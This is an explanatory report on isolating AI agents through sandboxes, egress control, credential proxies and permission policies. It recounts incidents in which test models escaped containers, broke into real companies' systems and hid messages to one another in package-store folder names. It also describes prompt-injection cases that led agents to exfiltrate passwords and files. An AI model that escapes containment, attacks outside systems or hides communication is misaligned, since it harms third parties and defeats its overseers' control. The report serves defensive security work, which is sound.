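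*Tide* (2026) explains that cloud platforms such as AgentCore and E2B give each agent a microVM because one server runs agents from many customers, and a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between them.

Amazon chose ordinary containers over microVMs and gVisor for its own training runs. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service, which created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks to train coding agents. The agents' code runs in the containers with administrator rights. MicroVMs would have required either physical servers without a virtualisation layer or virtual machines inside other virtual machines, and gVisor only partly supported the filter that Amazon uses to block outgoing traffic. The paper explicitly doesn't claim protection against a malicious neighbour. The risk is smaller than on a public platform because the code comes from Amazon's own models, but the containers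 still share a kernel with other work on the same server.

### What each kind costs

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, measured their own Linux sandbox and the container software Docker on a workstation. Their start-up time for gVisor didn't come from those tests. The other gVisor figures are approximate and come from *Caging the Agents* by Maiti (2026), who ran nine agents at a healthcare technology company. The Firecracker figures come from Justin Lin's notes on a 2020 paper by its developers. The machines and workloads differed, so small differences between rows mean little.

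| Sandbox | An escape needs a flaw in | Start-up | Cost while running | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process (Sandlock) | The host's kernel or Sandlock | 0.006 s | No measurable slowdown of a Redis database; 0.035 ms per exchange if Sandlock checks each message | Ran common build tools unmodified; needs Linux 6.12 or later |
| Container (Docker) | The host's kernel or the container software | 0.26 s | Redis at 76% of normal speed; no added delay on open connections | Runs more programs than gVisor |
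| gVisor | Both the Sentry and the host's kernel | 0.2 s | 2–5 ms per new connection; 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads | Only the Linux features it has rebuilt |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Firecracker or the hypervisor | 0.125–0.15 s (2020) | 3 MB of memory per machine; network speed of 15 Gbit/s, against 44 on the host (2020) | Unmodified Linux programs; no graphics processors |

Docker slows Redis more than older research would suggest. *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance* (2026) cites studies in which containers ran almost as fast as programs outside them, except in disk-heavy work. The ranking of sandboxes by strength isn't fully settled. Prasakis considers microVMs stronger than containers, but leaves open how they compare with Seatbelt, the kernel-enforced sandbox on Apple's computers, because that depends on the attacks one expects.

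Cloud companies can give every agent its own virtual machine because Firecracker uses only 3 MB of memory for each. QEMU, a conventional program for running virtual machines, used about 131 MB for each, so a thousand of them would need 131 GB before the agents did anything, compared with 3 GB for Firecracker. The agents' own software needs far more memory than Firecracker does, and it occupies that memory even when idle. In samples from two groups of Amazon's training runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model's next step.

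Start-up delays matter most on a personal computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Starting a new sandbox for each of 30 commands would add about eight seconds with Docker and about a fifth of a second with Sandlock. The delays matter less for a hosted agent, which can keep one sandbox for a whole session and already waits half a second to three seconds for each response from its model.

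Loading software often takes much longer than starting the sandbox. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, timed a container whose image was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15.0 to download and unpack a layer with three large Python packages. Their system instead restores a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with packages already loaded. In their tests, this took:

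restore time = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × snapshot size in megabytes

A 32 MB snapshot would be ready in about 0.42 seconds. A larger snapshot contains more packages but takes longer to restore, so Readie keeps a set of small snapshots and, for each script, picks the one with the lowest expected total time.

### Choosing the files

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a test of an agent running without firm limits on files and connections. In February 2026, a researcher at the company tricked a colleague into giving the coding agent Claude Code a harmful prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud passwords and send the contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the agent's own user, little marked them as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have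 prevented the theft, by keeping the file out of reach or blocking the connection.

A sandbox can block access to most files by not including them. For the folders it does include, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork has three settings: read only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. Receipt Sorter would need to read the receipts folder and write to the folder with the spreadsheet. It could still enter wrong figures in the spreadsheet, because its task requires write access.

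Other designs delay changes so that someone can review them. Sandlock can store everything a program writes in a separate place and later apply or discard it. Tracekit Box, a microVM sandbox (Ghosh, 2026), gives the agent a copy of a code folder without the files that usually hold passwords. When the job ends, it lists the agent's changes. Changes to files that could affect later runs, such as those that control automatic builds, need explicit consent.

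### Egress control

Egress control determines which outside addresses a program may contact, and how. The usual method is an allowlist, which blocks every destination the operator hasn't approved. Maiti wrote a separate list for each type of agent. Development agents could reach their model, a code repository and a planning tool, while operations agents could reach their model and two messaging services. In Amazon's training service, rules on both outgoing and incoming traffic raised the median time to create a container from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds.

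An allowlist usually contains names, but kernels and firewalls work with numeric addresses. Large websites change their addresses often, so Maiti's lists needed regular updates or software that follows the changes. Sandlock looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and keeps the result. This stops an attacker from pointing an approved name at a different machine later, but a connection may fail if the real site changes its address.

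Tracekit Box avoids the problem by giving its virtual machine no network card. The agent can communicate with the outside world only through a proxy, a program on the host that makes connections for it. For a website on the allowlist, this works as follows:

1. The agent asks the proxy for the site by name.
2. The host looks up the address and refuses it if it belongs to an internal system, such as the service from which cloud machines obtain their credentials.
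3. A separate program, the signer, allows or denies the connection and records the decision.
4. The proxy connects to the exact address it has checked. If the connection is encrypted, it also confirms that the agent's first message names the same site.

If the site isn't on the list, a person at the host must also approve it within two minutes. The host looks up the site's address only after this approval, because the lookup could carry stolen data hidden in the site's name.

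A proxy can also restrict what a program does on an approved site, such as by letting it read pages but not upload files. Encryption hides these details unless the program accepts a special certificate that lets the proxy read its traffic. Some programs reject this certificate because their developers made them accept only the site's own. When the proxy doesn't read encrypted traffic, it can restrict only the destination. For example, if Receipt Sorter may contact the owner's mail service to send the monthly total, the altered copy can use the same service to send every receipt to its "archive" address.

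### Keeping credentials outside

A program can't leak a password or access key that it never receives. Maiti found 12 keys in one agent's start-up file, and all of a second agent's credentials in a settings file that every program on the machine could read. He moved the keys to a separate container that adds them to the agents' outgoing requests.

Tracekit Box does this with placeholders. Receipt Sorter's script would receive a meaningless string instead of its access key and send that string in its request for exchange rates. The proxy replaces the string with the real key only if the request is going to the exchange-rate service and the string is in the agreed place. It also removes the key from the reply, in case the service repeats it.

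Keeping the key outside the sandbox prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse it. An attacker who controls a running agent can send requests through the proxy, and the external service will treat them as the owner's. The attacker loses this access when the session ends, whereas a stolen key works until someone cancels it. Claude Cowork limits misuse further by giving its virtual machine a temporary token with fewer rights than the user's own login.

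### Starting afresh

Many platforms discard the sandbox after use, as AWS does with AgentCore's microVMs. This removes any malicious program an attacker left behind, along with data the next user shouldn't see. Readie discards its container most frequently, after every script.

Cleaning a used sandbox is less reliable than creating a new one. Amazon's training service tests agents' code in containers and can reuse each one up to eight times. Resetting the code folder doesn't undo changes elsewhere, such as newly installed packages, so the service also restores a list of items to their original state. It deletes the container if the restoration fails, but it doesn't detect changes to anything that isn't on the list.

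Users also want to keep some of an agent's work between sessions. Anthropic warns that an instruction planted in the agent's saved memory or in a shared folder will return each time the agent starts, even in a new sandbox. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Mac users, starts a new machine for every session but lets users save installed packages and settings for later sessions, so a harmful package saved this way would return too.

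### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic chose a different kind of sandbox for each of its three main agent products. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. The code never reaches the user's computer, so the sandbox mainly has to protect Anthropic's systems and isolate customers from each other. The drawback is that the agent can't access files on the user's computer, and the files in its workspace last for only one session.

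Claude Code works on a programmer's own machine, because a coding agent needs the programmer's files and tools to be of much use. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic expected that programmers could judge these requests, but users approved about 93% of them and paid less attention the more they saw. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox lets the agent write only in its workspace and blocks the network by default. It reduced requests by 84%. The agent can still read files outside the workspace, so the network rule has to keep their contents from leaving the machine.

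Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to tell whether a shell command is dangerous. Anthropic wanted a boundary that didn't depend on their judgement, so it built a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel on the user's computer. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user has shared, and passwords stay outside it in the computer's password store.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside this virtual machine, so no part of it outside could grant an exception to the rules. But Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model and the user outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic considers the effect on security minimal, which is plausible for code that the agent writes and runs. It also moved locally installed tools outside, because some need direct access to other programs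 on the computer. The virtual machine doesn't confine those tools, so users and administrators have to decide whether to trust them, as with any other software.

### Sandlock, SideKernel and Tracekit Box

Sandlock lets programmers confine individual commands without administrator rights. The kernel uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce fixed rules, such as which folders a program may read. A supervisor program outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular site.

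Sandlock can also divide a task into stages with different rights. For Receipt Sorter, one stage could read the receipts without network access and pass only the currencies and dates to a second stage, which could contact the exchange-rate service but not read the receipts. A hijacked first stage could still hide private data in what it passes on. Wang and Zheng found that Sandlock behaved correctly in all ten of their tests, but they exclude attacks on the kernel and recommend microVMs for platforms that run code from hostile strangers.

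SideKernel gives up some control to make a microVM easier to use. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 people who used AI coding agents, only 26 currently ran them in a sandbox. Of the 35 who had never done so, 21 had never considered it. The respondents were mostly engineers, and a third worked in security, so sandbox use is probably lower among the public.

SideKernel therefore gives the agent the user's current folder automatically, shares the user's Claude login through a proxy, and makes network services inside the sandbox available on the Mac. The agent can change or delete anything in that folder, and a malicious one could offer harmful services to the Mac. SideKernel's only two network settings allow either all outside connections or only those to Claude's own service. SideKernel passed 19 of 23 usability tests, the same number as Docker's commercial product, but Prasakis designed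 both the tests and the sandbox. Nobody has formally reviewed its security.

Tracekit Box emphasizes control and evidence more. Its signer approves each command that the host starts in the machine, each outside connection, and each changed file that returns to the owner's folder. It signs the records so that others can detect later changes. The system passed 13 scripted tests, including attempts to reach a forbidden address and to send a key in the wrong place. Ghosh hasn't yet tested it with a capable agent instructed to escape, or measured its speed. The records also leave out what happens entirely inside the machine. If the agent starts a script that runs a hundred commands, those commands appear in the records only if they attempt an outside connection or change a file that the owner gets back.

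## How do sandboxes fail?

Sandlock and Tracekit Box passed all their designers' tests, but sandboxes in everyday use have let programs and data escape. There are five main causes. The software that forms the boundary may contain a flaw, or the operator may misconfigure it. Part of the agent may run outside the boundary. The operator may approve a connection that can do more than intended. And many people run agents with no sandbox.

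Each cause needs a different remedy. A software update can fix a flaw, but it won't help if someone has left the network connection open. ComplexDiscovery, a publication for legal and security professionals, therefore warned against treating the AI incidents of summer 2026 as one escape repeated at four companies.

### Flaws in the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models worked in containers without direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial product that fetches packages from public registries and stores them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had used a previously unknown flaw in this service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. According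 to OpenAI's later technical report, they obtained production passwords and downloaded four private code repositories.

Agents took control of OpenAI's Artifactory service in late June, and on 4 July it stopped working under their traffic. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different flaw.

The containers also failed. On 9 July, two agents independently gained administrator rights on the virtual machine that ran their containers. OpenAI's network controls stopped one of them from reaching the internet directly, so it went through Artifactory instead. On 19 July, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take over the machine it ran on.

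OpenAI then required every workload in this research environment to run in a microVM, blocked all outbound access at first, and removed Artifactory. Unlike a patch, removing a service also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet, but in this case agents lose a convenient way to install software.

### Test environments left open to the internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. In these exercises, a model has to find a piece of secret data on a fictional company's computers. The testing firm Irregular had built the environments. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection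 was open and neither company had noticed.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Other developers had used the same testing firm, Irregular. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed that an error by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model hacked another company. OpenAI said the firm's error had also given its models internet access. Google confirmed its own case in September, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

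| Developer | Model | What it did to real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database of live records |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, then used passwords from one of them |
| Anthropic | Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
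| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Meta | One model | Exploited a security flaw at another company |
| Google | Gemini | Entered three systems with guessed or publicly posted passwords, and stopped on realising they were real |

Meta said its case involved no sandbox escape. Anthropic's incidents did not involve one either, since the models used a connection that was already open.

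These cases are not independent, because one supplier's mistake affected four developers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular traces all the disclosures to a single test scenario, in which a fictional company's name happened to match a real web domain. This only partly fits Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents came from three different scenarios. Irregular may be referring only to the scenario with the shared name.

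Irregular also says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's rate was six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. These rates count attacks on real systems, so they don't measure how often the environment was misconfigured. An open connection causes no visible trouble until a program uses it. Ordinary security alarms were little help because a test of hacking skills sets them off even when it goes as planned.

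Anthropic has changed its explanation of the models' part in these incidents. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence that they were not in a simulation, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been properly closed off from the internet.

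In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. It now asks its testing partners to do the following:

- Block all outside connections by default, except the one to the model, and keep access keys outside the environment.
- Verify this configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close human supervision.
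- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model leaves the agreed scope.
- Tell the model that it must not use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet.

The checks must be repeated because a correct configuration can become wrong. Irregular plans to recheck its fictional names before each run, since someone may register a matching domain at any time. When Anthropic reviewed its recent evaluations, it found several more sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to harm outside the sandbox.

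The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own tests, and some took unauthorised actions there. No sandbox failed in that case, because the institute had chosen to leave the network open.

### Parts of the agent outside the boundary

A sandbox can't restrict code that runs before its protections take effect. When a programmer opens a project folder in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to run code before the programmer had answered. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, and those settings can include commands that run automatically. Opening a stranger's project just to review it could therefore run the stranger's commands.

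Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it reads or acts on a project's settings. Anthropic advises other developers to treat project files and local connections with the same suspicion as requests from the internet, because they may also come from strangers.

Tools can also run outside the sandbox. Pirch and colleagues rated the sandboxing in three of the four agents they examined as only partial. One of them, IronClaw, runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox when the agent calls them directly, but not when the agent calls them through an MCP server, a separate program that offers tools to agents in a standard format.

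NemoClaw, the fourth agent, puts the whole agent inside the sandbox. This solves most of the problem, but it doesn't protect the agent's parts from one another. A malicious skill can still replace a trusted tool with a different one. Putting everything inside the sandbox also isn't always practical, as Anthropic found when it had to move Claude Cowork's local tools back out of it.

### Approved addresses

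An allowlist can work as configured and still let data out. Claude Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers, where its model runs, so their address was on the allowlist. But customers can also upload files to their Anthropic accounts at that address. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a document could make Claude send a user's files to an attacker's account. The network filter let the files through because the destination was on the list.

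Anthropic concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there. It added a proxy that accepts requests to its servers only if they carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so a request that uses an attacker's access key now fails. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's. Because of that location, a program that took over the guest kernel could probably bypass the proxy.

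The fix depends on Anthropic's knowledge of its own service. An operator who approves someone else's website has to find out what else the site can do, and whether that has changed since. For example, many sites where programmers download code also let them publish it. For a simple task, the operator can avoid these checks by replacing the website with a narrow function. Receipt Sorter's script could give a helper program a currency and a date and get back one number, instead of contacting the exchange-rate service itself.

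### The confinement problem

Even this narrow function can leak data. A malicious version of Receipt Sorter could choose its currencies and dates so that their sequence spells out a password to anyone who can see the requests. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general difficulty of giving private data to a program someone else wrote and being certain that the program can't pass it on.

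Lampson distinguished three kinds of channel through which a confined program might leak information. Storage channels are places where the program can write and someone else can read, such as a shared file. Legitimate channels are outputs that the program has a good reason to produce. His example was the bill for its services, since the amount could encode a little information. Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as the program's load on the processor.

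A covert channel needs only a resource that one program can affect and another can observe. Suppose two malicious skills run in separate sandboxes on the same machine. One can read private files but has no network access, and the other has network access but can't read the files. The first can send bits by alternating between heavy work and idling, which the second detects as changes in its own speed. At ten bits a second, a 256-bit access key would take 26 seconds to send, but a one-megabyte scan of a receipt would take more than nine days.

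Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. Few useful agents could work that way. Without total isolation, the data's owner has to decide what the program may send through legitimate and covert channels, and the system has to enforce that decision, for instance by making the program run at a fixed pace, which wastes computing time. Operators can make covert channels slower and less reliable, but some leakage remains possible as long as programs share a processor, memory or a network, because each program's use affects what is left for the others.

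Signalling through a shared processor hardly matters for many agents, because an attacker who can send an email has an easier way to get data out. It matters most on a platform that runs strangers' agents side by side, has closed the easier routes and holds short, valuable secrets. Keeping access keys outside the sandbox removes the most attractive target. Giving each owner a separate physical machine removes the shared processor, but costs much more.

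OpenAI's test environment had a simpler leak, through shared storage. Each run had its own container, but all of them used the same login for Artifactory, a service that stores software packages. Starting in May, agents left one another notes there without needing to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI restricted their use of the service in early July, but within days agents were putting messages in folder names. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 package collections that agents had used for messages, and it later removed the service.

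Personal agents have similar channels that their owners can't remove. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that email, Slack and shared documents could serve the same role as the package store. An instruction that hijacks one agent could then spread to the next, as a computer worm does. Anthropic came close to this situation by accident after the test in which Claude Code sent cloud passwords to an outside address. Staff discussed the harmful prompt on Slack, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added distinctive text to the discussion so it could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

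### Does established software hold?

Anthropic concludes from its experience with three products that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". It says that gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors have been dependable, and that the failures were in its own newer software. The cases it describes, and two from elsewhere, support this to different degrees.

| Case | What failed | Does it support the claim? | Who selected it |
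|---|---|---|---|
| Settings read before consent (three reports) | Anthropic's start-up code | Yes | Anthropic |
| Approved address (one report) | The rule in Anthropic's proxy | Partly | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's test environment | Artifactory and the container boundary | No | OpenAI, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in |
| Escape from an ordinary virtual machine | The virtual machine | No | A tester quoted by Schneier |

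The approved-address case only partly supports the claim, because the proxy followed its rule, and a well-established firewall with the same rule would also have let the files through. The remaining evidence is three similar reports about one program. Anthropic chose them from its own products and does not say how many reports it received in total or how many concerned the established parts. Attackers also tend to use the easiest way in, so the established software may have held up partly because few attackers needed to break it.

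The evidence from other companies is mixed. In OpenAI's case, a widely used commercial product and the Linux kernel failed. But one of OpenAI's agents also took over a customer's container at the cloud company Modal, and Modal confirmed that its isolation had held. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who tried to contain GPT-5.6-Cyber in an off-the-shelf virtual machine and concluded that this was not enough. The tester blamed the amount of software exposed to the agent, including ordinary features such as a display. MicroVMs leave out most of those features, so they may do better.

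Anthropic's lesson is therefore useful for deciding what to inspect first, but it is weak evidence that established software will keep containing agents. That software's good record comes mainly from withstanding years of attacks by people, and agents can now find unknown flaws. Anthropic seems to share this doubt. In August it reported finding no case of a model breaking out of its own evaluation sandboxes, but it moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation. It also has unreleased models try to escape from its virtualisation software so that it can fix the weaknesses they find.

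### What isolation costs, and agents without it

A company may have to choose between sandboxing an agent and monitoring it live, because a sandbox also keeps security software out. Many companies install programs on their employees' computers to look for signs of an attack. To such a program, Claude Cowork's virtual machine is a single process whose contents it can't inspect. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of Cowork's activity afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

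Isolation can also break tools. When Cowork's local tools still ran inside the virtual machine, updates to the machine could stop them working. Irregular argues that blocking internet access also makes some evaluations less realistic, because real attackers use the internet.

Such inconveniences help explain why many people do without a sandbox. In Prasakis's survey of 68 coding-agent users, 26 had a sandbox, seven had given theirs up and 35 had never tried one. Nine of those 35 thought the extra security wasn't worth the effort. The 33 current and former users complained most often about network connections and about having to set up their tools and logins again (eight people each), followed by difficulty sharing files (seven). Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts, a start-up community and his university, and treats the results as anecdotal.

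A sandbox could have prevented the password theft in Anthropic's February test, but users have to switch it on and keep it on. Cowork always runs the agent's code in its virtual machine, so users don't have to make that choice. Programmers can choose their own tools, so a sandbox for them also has to be convenient. Of the 26 current users in Prasakis's survey, only nine reported no significant difficulties.

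## Which permissions should each agent hold?

A sandbox that filters by address can't distinguish a rent payment from a payment to a thief once an operator has approved the bank's address. Permissions allow finer control. A permission explicitly allows one agent to perform one kind of action on one kind of object, often under conditions. The hotel-booking agent, for example, may book rooms on approved sites for up to €300 a night. The platform refuses any request that no permission covers.

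*Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides on a classic 1975 paper, states this default as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The default makes mistakes easier to find. If an operator forgets to allow something, a task fails and someone complains. If an operator instead lists forbidden actions and leaves one out, nobody may notice until an agent misuses it.

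### Least privilege

A program should hold only the permissions its task needs. *The "PRINCIPLE OF LEAST PRIVILEGE" AND MULTICS* (Saltzer, 1973) credits this principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles two years later in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege* (2005) reproduces their reasons. The principle mainly limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also reduces the interactions between privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely.

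The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent because its task keeps changing. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of an agent that can send money. It needs this permission when its owner asks it to refund a customer, but not when asked to summarize the inbox. A fixed policy has to allow payments during both tasks or neither.

Personal agents are still far from this ideal. Pirch and colleagues found only limited privilege management in the four OpenClaw-style agents they examined. IronClaw, the one designed for security, had four coarse permissions for sandboxed tools, such as reading workspace files and calling other tools. The researchers recommend that skills declare the permissions they need, so that a weather skill, for instance, can't read private email.

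### Roles, attributes and tokens

Many platforms assign rights by role. An administrator gives the role "bookkeeper" a set of permissions, then assigns agents to it. This is easy to manage, because one change to the role applies to every agent that has it. But every bookkeeper has the same rights, whatever task it is working on.

A platform can instead decide each request by its attributes, such as the amount, the recipient, the time and the task. A rule might allow payments of up to €500 to known suppliers on weekdays. Such rules can match permissions closely to a task, but someone has to write them, and they work only if the attributes are accurate.

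An agent can also hold permissions as tokens, called capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a token for each action an agent proposes. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token allows one transfer and expires after 30 seconds. Each token also names the agent and session, so another agent can't use a stolen one.

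Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities differ fundamentally from conventional access control. A platform can still combine the two, for example by using an agent's role to determine which capability tokens it can request and the attributes of each request to determine whether it gets one.

### AgentScape's roles

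AgentScape, a platform for mobile agents, used roles with parameters. Oey and colleagues give this example:

| Role | Rights |
|---|---|
| BasicAgent | Migrate(*), Execute, AccessRes(CPU, Memory) |
| TrustedAgent | Migrate(*), Execute, AccessRes(CPU, Memory, PriceDB) |

The asterisk means the agent may move to any location, and the names after AccessRes are the resources it may use. When an agent asks for the price database, PriceDB, a security manager checks whether any of the agent's roles includes it. A BasicAgent's request fails. Administrators assign the roles, although a platform could also base them on a reputation score. Where several hosts form one location, a host and the location can each have a policy, and an action goes ahead only if both policies allow it.

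A new agent receives at most the roles of its owner, so an owner without access to the price database can't use an agent to get in. If the owner loses a role, the agent loses it too. Owners can restrict their agents further, for instance by forbidding them to buy anything. They have good reason to, since an owner may have access to years of private mail and a company bank account. Anthropic has not settled whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

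Oey and colleagues recommend ready-made policies because many administrators have neither the interest nor the training to write their own. They describe two extremes:

- **Closed world.** All locations know and trust one another. The platform authenticates each agent's owner, then lets the agent do anything and logs its security-relevant actions for later examination.
- **Hostile world.** The platform enforces limits on each resource and immediately suspends an agent that exceeds them. An agent must return to its home host between visits to other hosts, so that one shop can't read or alter the price another shop quoted.

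The closed-world policy detects misuse but doesn't prevent it. The hostile-world policy slows agents down. Under this policy, an agent that compares prices at ten shops makes 20 moves, instead of the 11 it would make if it could go directly from shop to shop.

### A policy for an agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm has an agent that reads invoices and pays them. Its policy might be:

| Action | Object | Conditions |
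|---|---|---|
| Read | The invoice inbox | None |
| Read | The supplier list and purchase orders | None |
| Pay | A supplier on the list | The invoice matches an unpaid purchase order, the money goes to the account on the supplier list, and an employee approves any payment above €2,000 |
| Send a message | The firm's accountant | None |

If a fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name with new bank details, the agent may treat it as genuine and request the payment. The platform blocks the payment because the account isn't on the supplier list, and the agent can't add the account because it doesn't have permission to edit the list. But the policy doesn't protect the firm from a supplier that never delivers the goods, because the platform has no delivery records to check.

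OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which an invoice agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be allowed, but the renewal would commit the firm to a new contract, which was not part of the agent's task. A spending limit alone would not block the renewal, but the policy above would, because there is no purchase order.

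### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, lost its billing records. The company's compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in its own directory to store usage statistics. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

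The compiler was a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which one it was using. A check on file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, so that the user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

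Prompt injection makes confused deputies common because an agent reads text from strangers while acting with its owner's authority. Anyone who can email an agent can try to redirect it, whereas Tymshare's user had to find one program with an unusual permission.

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with 500 attacks each in two kinds of agent. The attacks succeeded on average 90.55% of the time against agents that chose each step as they went, and 79.05% against agents that planned first. These rates are far above the 3% in Gray Swan's contest, but the researchers used carefully crafted attacks, while the contest counted every attempt, including poor ones. Neither the paper's rates nor the contest's predict how often a deployed agent will fail.

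Tokens don't solve the whole problem, because the invoice agent needs the right to make payments and an attacker can still change the recipient. AGENTCAP therefore tracks where certain values come from. It blocks a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as an email. If the recipient also appears in the owner's request or another trusted source, the payment can go ahead.

### Harmless rights that are dangerous together

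An agent that can both read private mail and send messages can send the whole mailbox to a stranger if it follows a planted instruction. Without one of those permissions, it has either no private data to leak or no direct way to leak it. OpenAI therefore advises companies to review capabilities in combination as well as individually.

AGENTCAP lets an operator forbid an agent from holding certain rights together in the same session. A companion program checks every pair of rights before the policy takes effect. With *n* rights there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suresh and Gao's customer-service example has eight rights and therefore 28 pairs, six of which the policy prohibits. An agent with 600 tools would have 179,700 pairs, so in practice someone has to sort the tools into groups, such as "reads private data" and "sends data out".

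The rule applies only within one session, so an agent with lasting memory might read the mailbox in one session and send its notes in a later one. Suresh and Gao leave tracking data through such memory to future work.

Banning agents from having permission to both read and send messages would also stop an agent from answering its owner's mail. Narrowing the permission to send is often a better solution. For example, an invoice agent could read every invoice but send messages only to the accountant.

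Another option is information-flow control, which labels data and uses the labels to decide where an agent may send it. *APPA* (2026) tested such a system on 20 multi-step office scenarios and observed no successful attacks. When the system blocked an action, it also gave the agent a plan for continuing in a permitted way. Without these plans, refusals alone still prevented any successful attacks, but the agent completed only 35% of its tasks.

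### Permissions written for each task

Few people would write a new policy for every request they make, so several systems have a language model do it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe one that works as follows:

1. A model reads the owner's request and lists the tool calls the task needs, including the permitted arguments, such as the recipient of a message.
2. Before each call, ordinary software compares it with the list and blocks anything that doesn't match.
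3. After a call, the model may propose a new list based on what the agent has learned.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, determines whether the new list would permit any call that the old one did not. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval.

Suppose an owner asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list calls for sending a summary of recent email over Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for this, and the owner approves. The agent then learns the owner's Slack name, and the model limits messages to that name, which needs no approval. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but forwarding isn't one of its permitted actions, and adding it would need the owner's approval.

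Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work, in which attackers plant instructions in the data the agent reads. Suresh and Gao later used AgentDojo to test both Progent and AGENTCAP.

| Test | Successful attacks, before and after | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues (GPT-4o) | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
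| Progent, by Suresh and Gao (GPT-4o) | 45.6% → about 5% | 79 → 66 of 97 |
| AGENTCAP, by Suresh and Gao (GPT-4o) | 45.6% → 5.1% | 79 → 76 of 97 |
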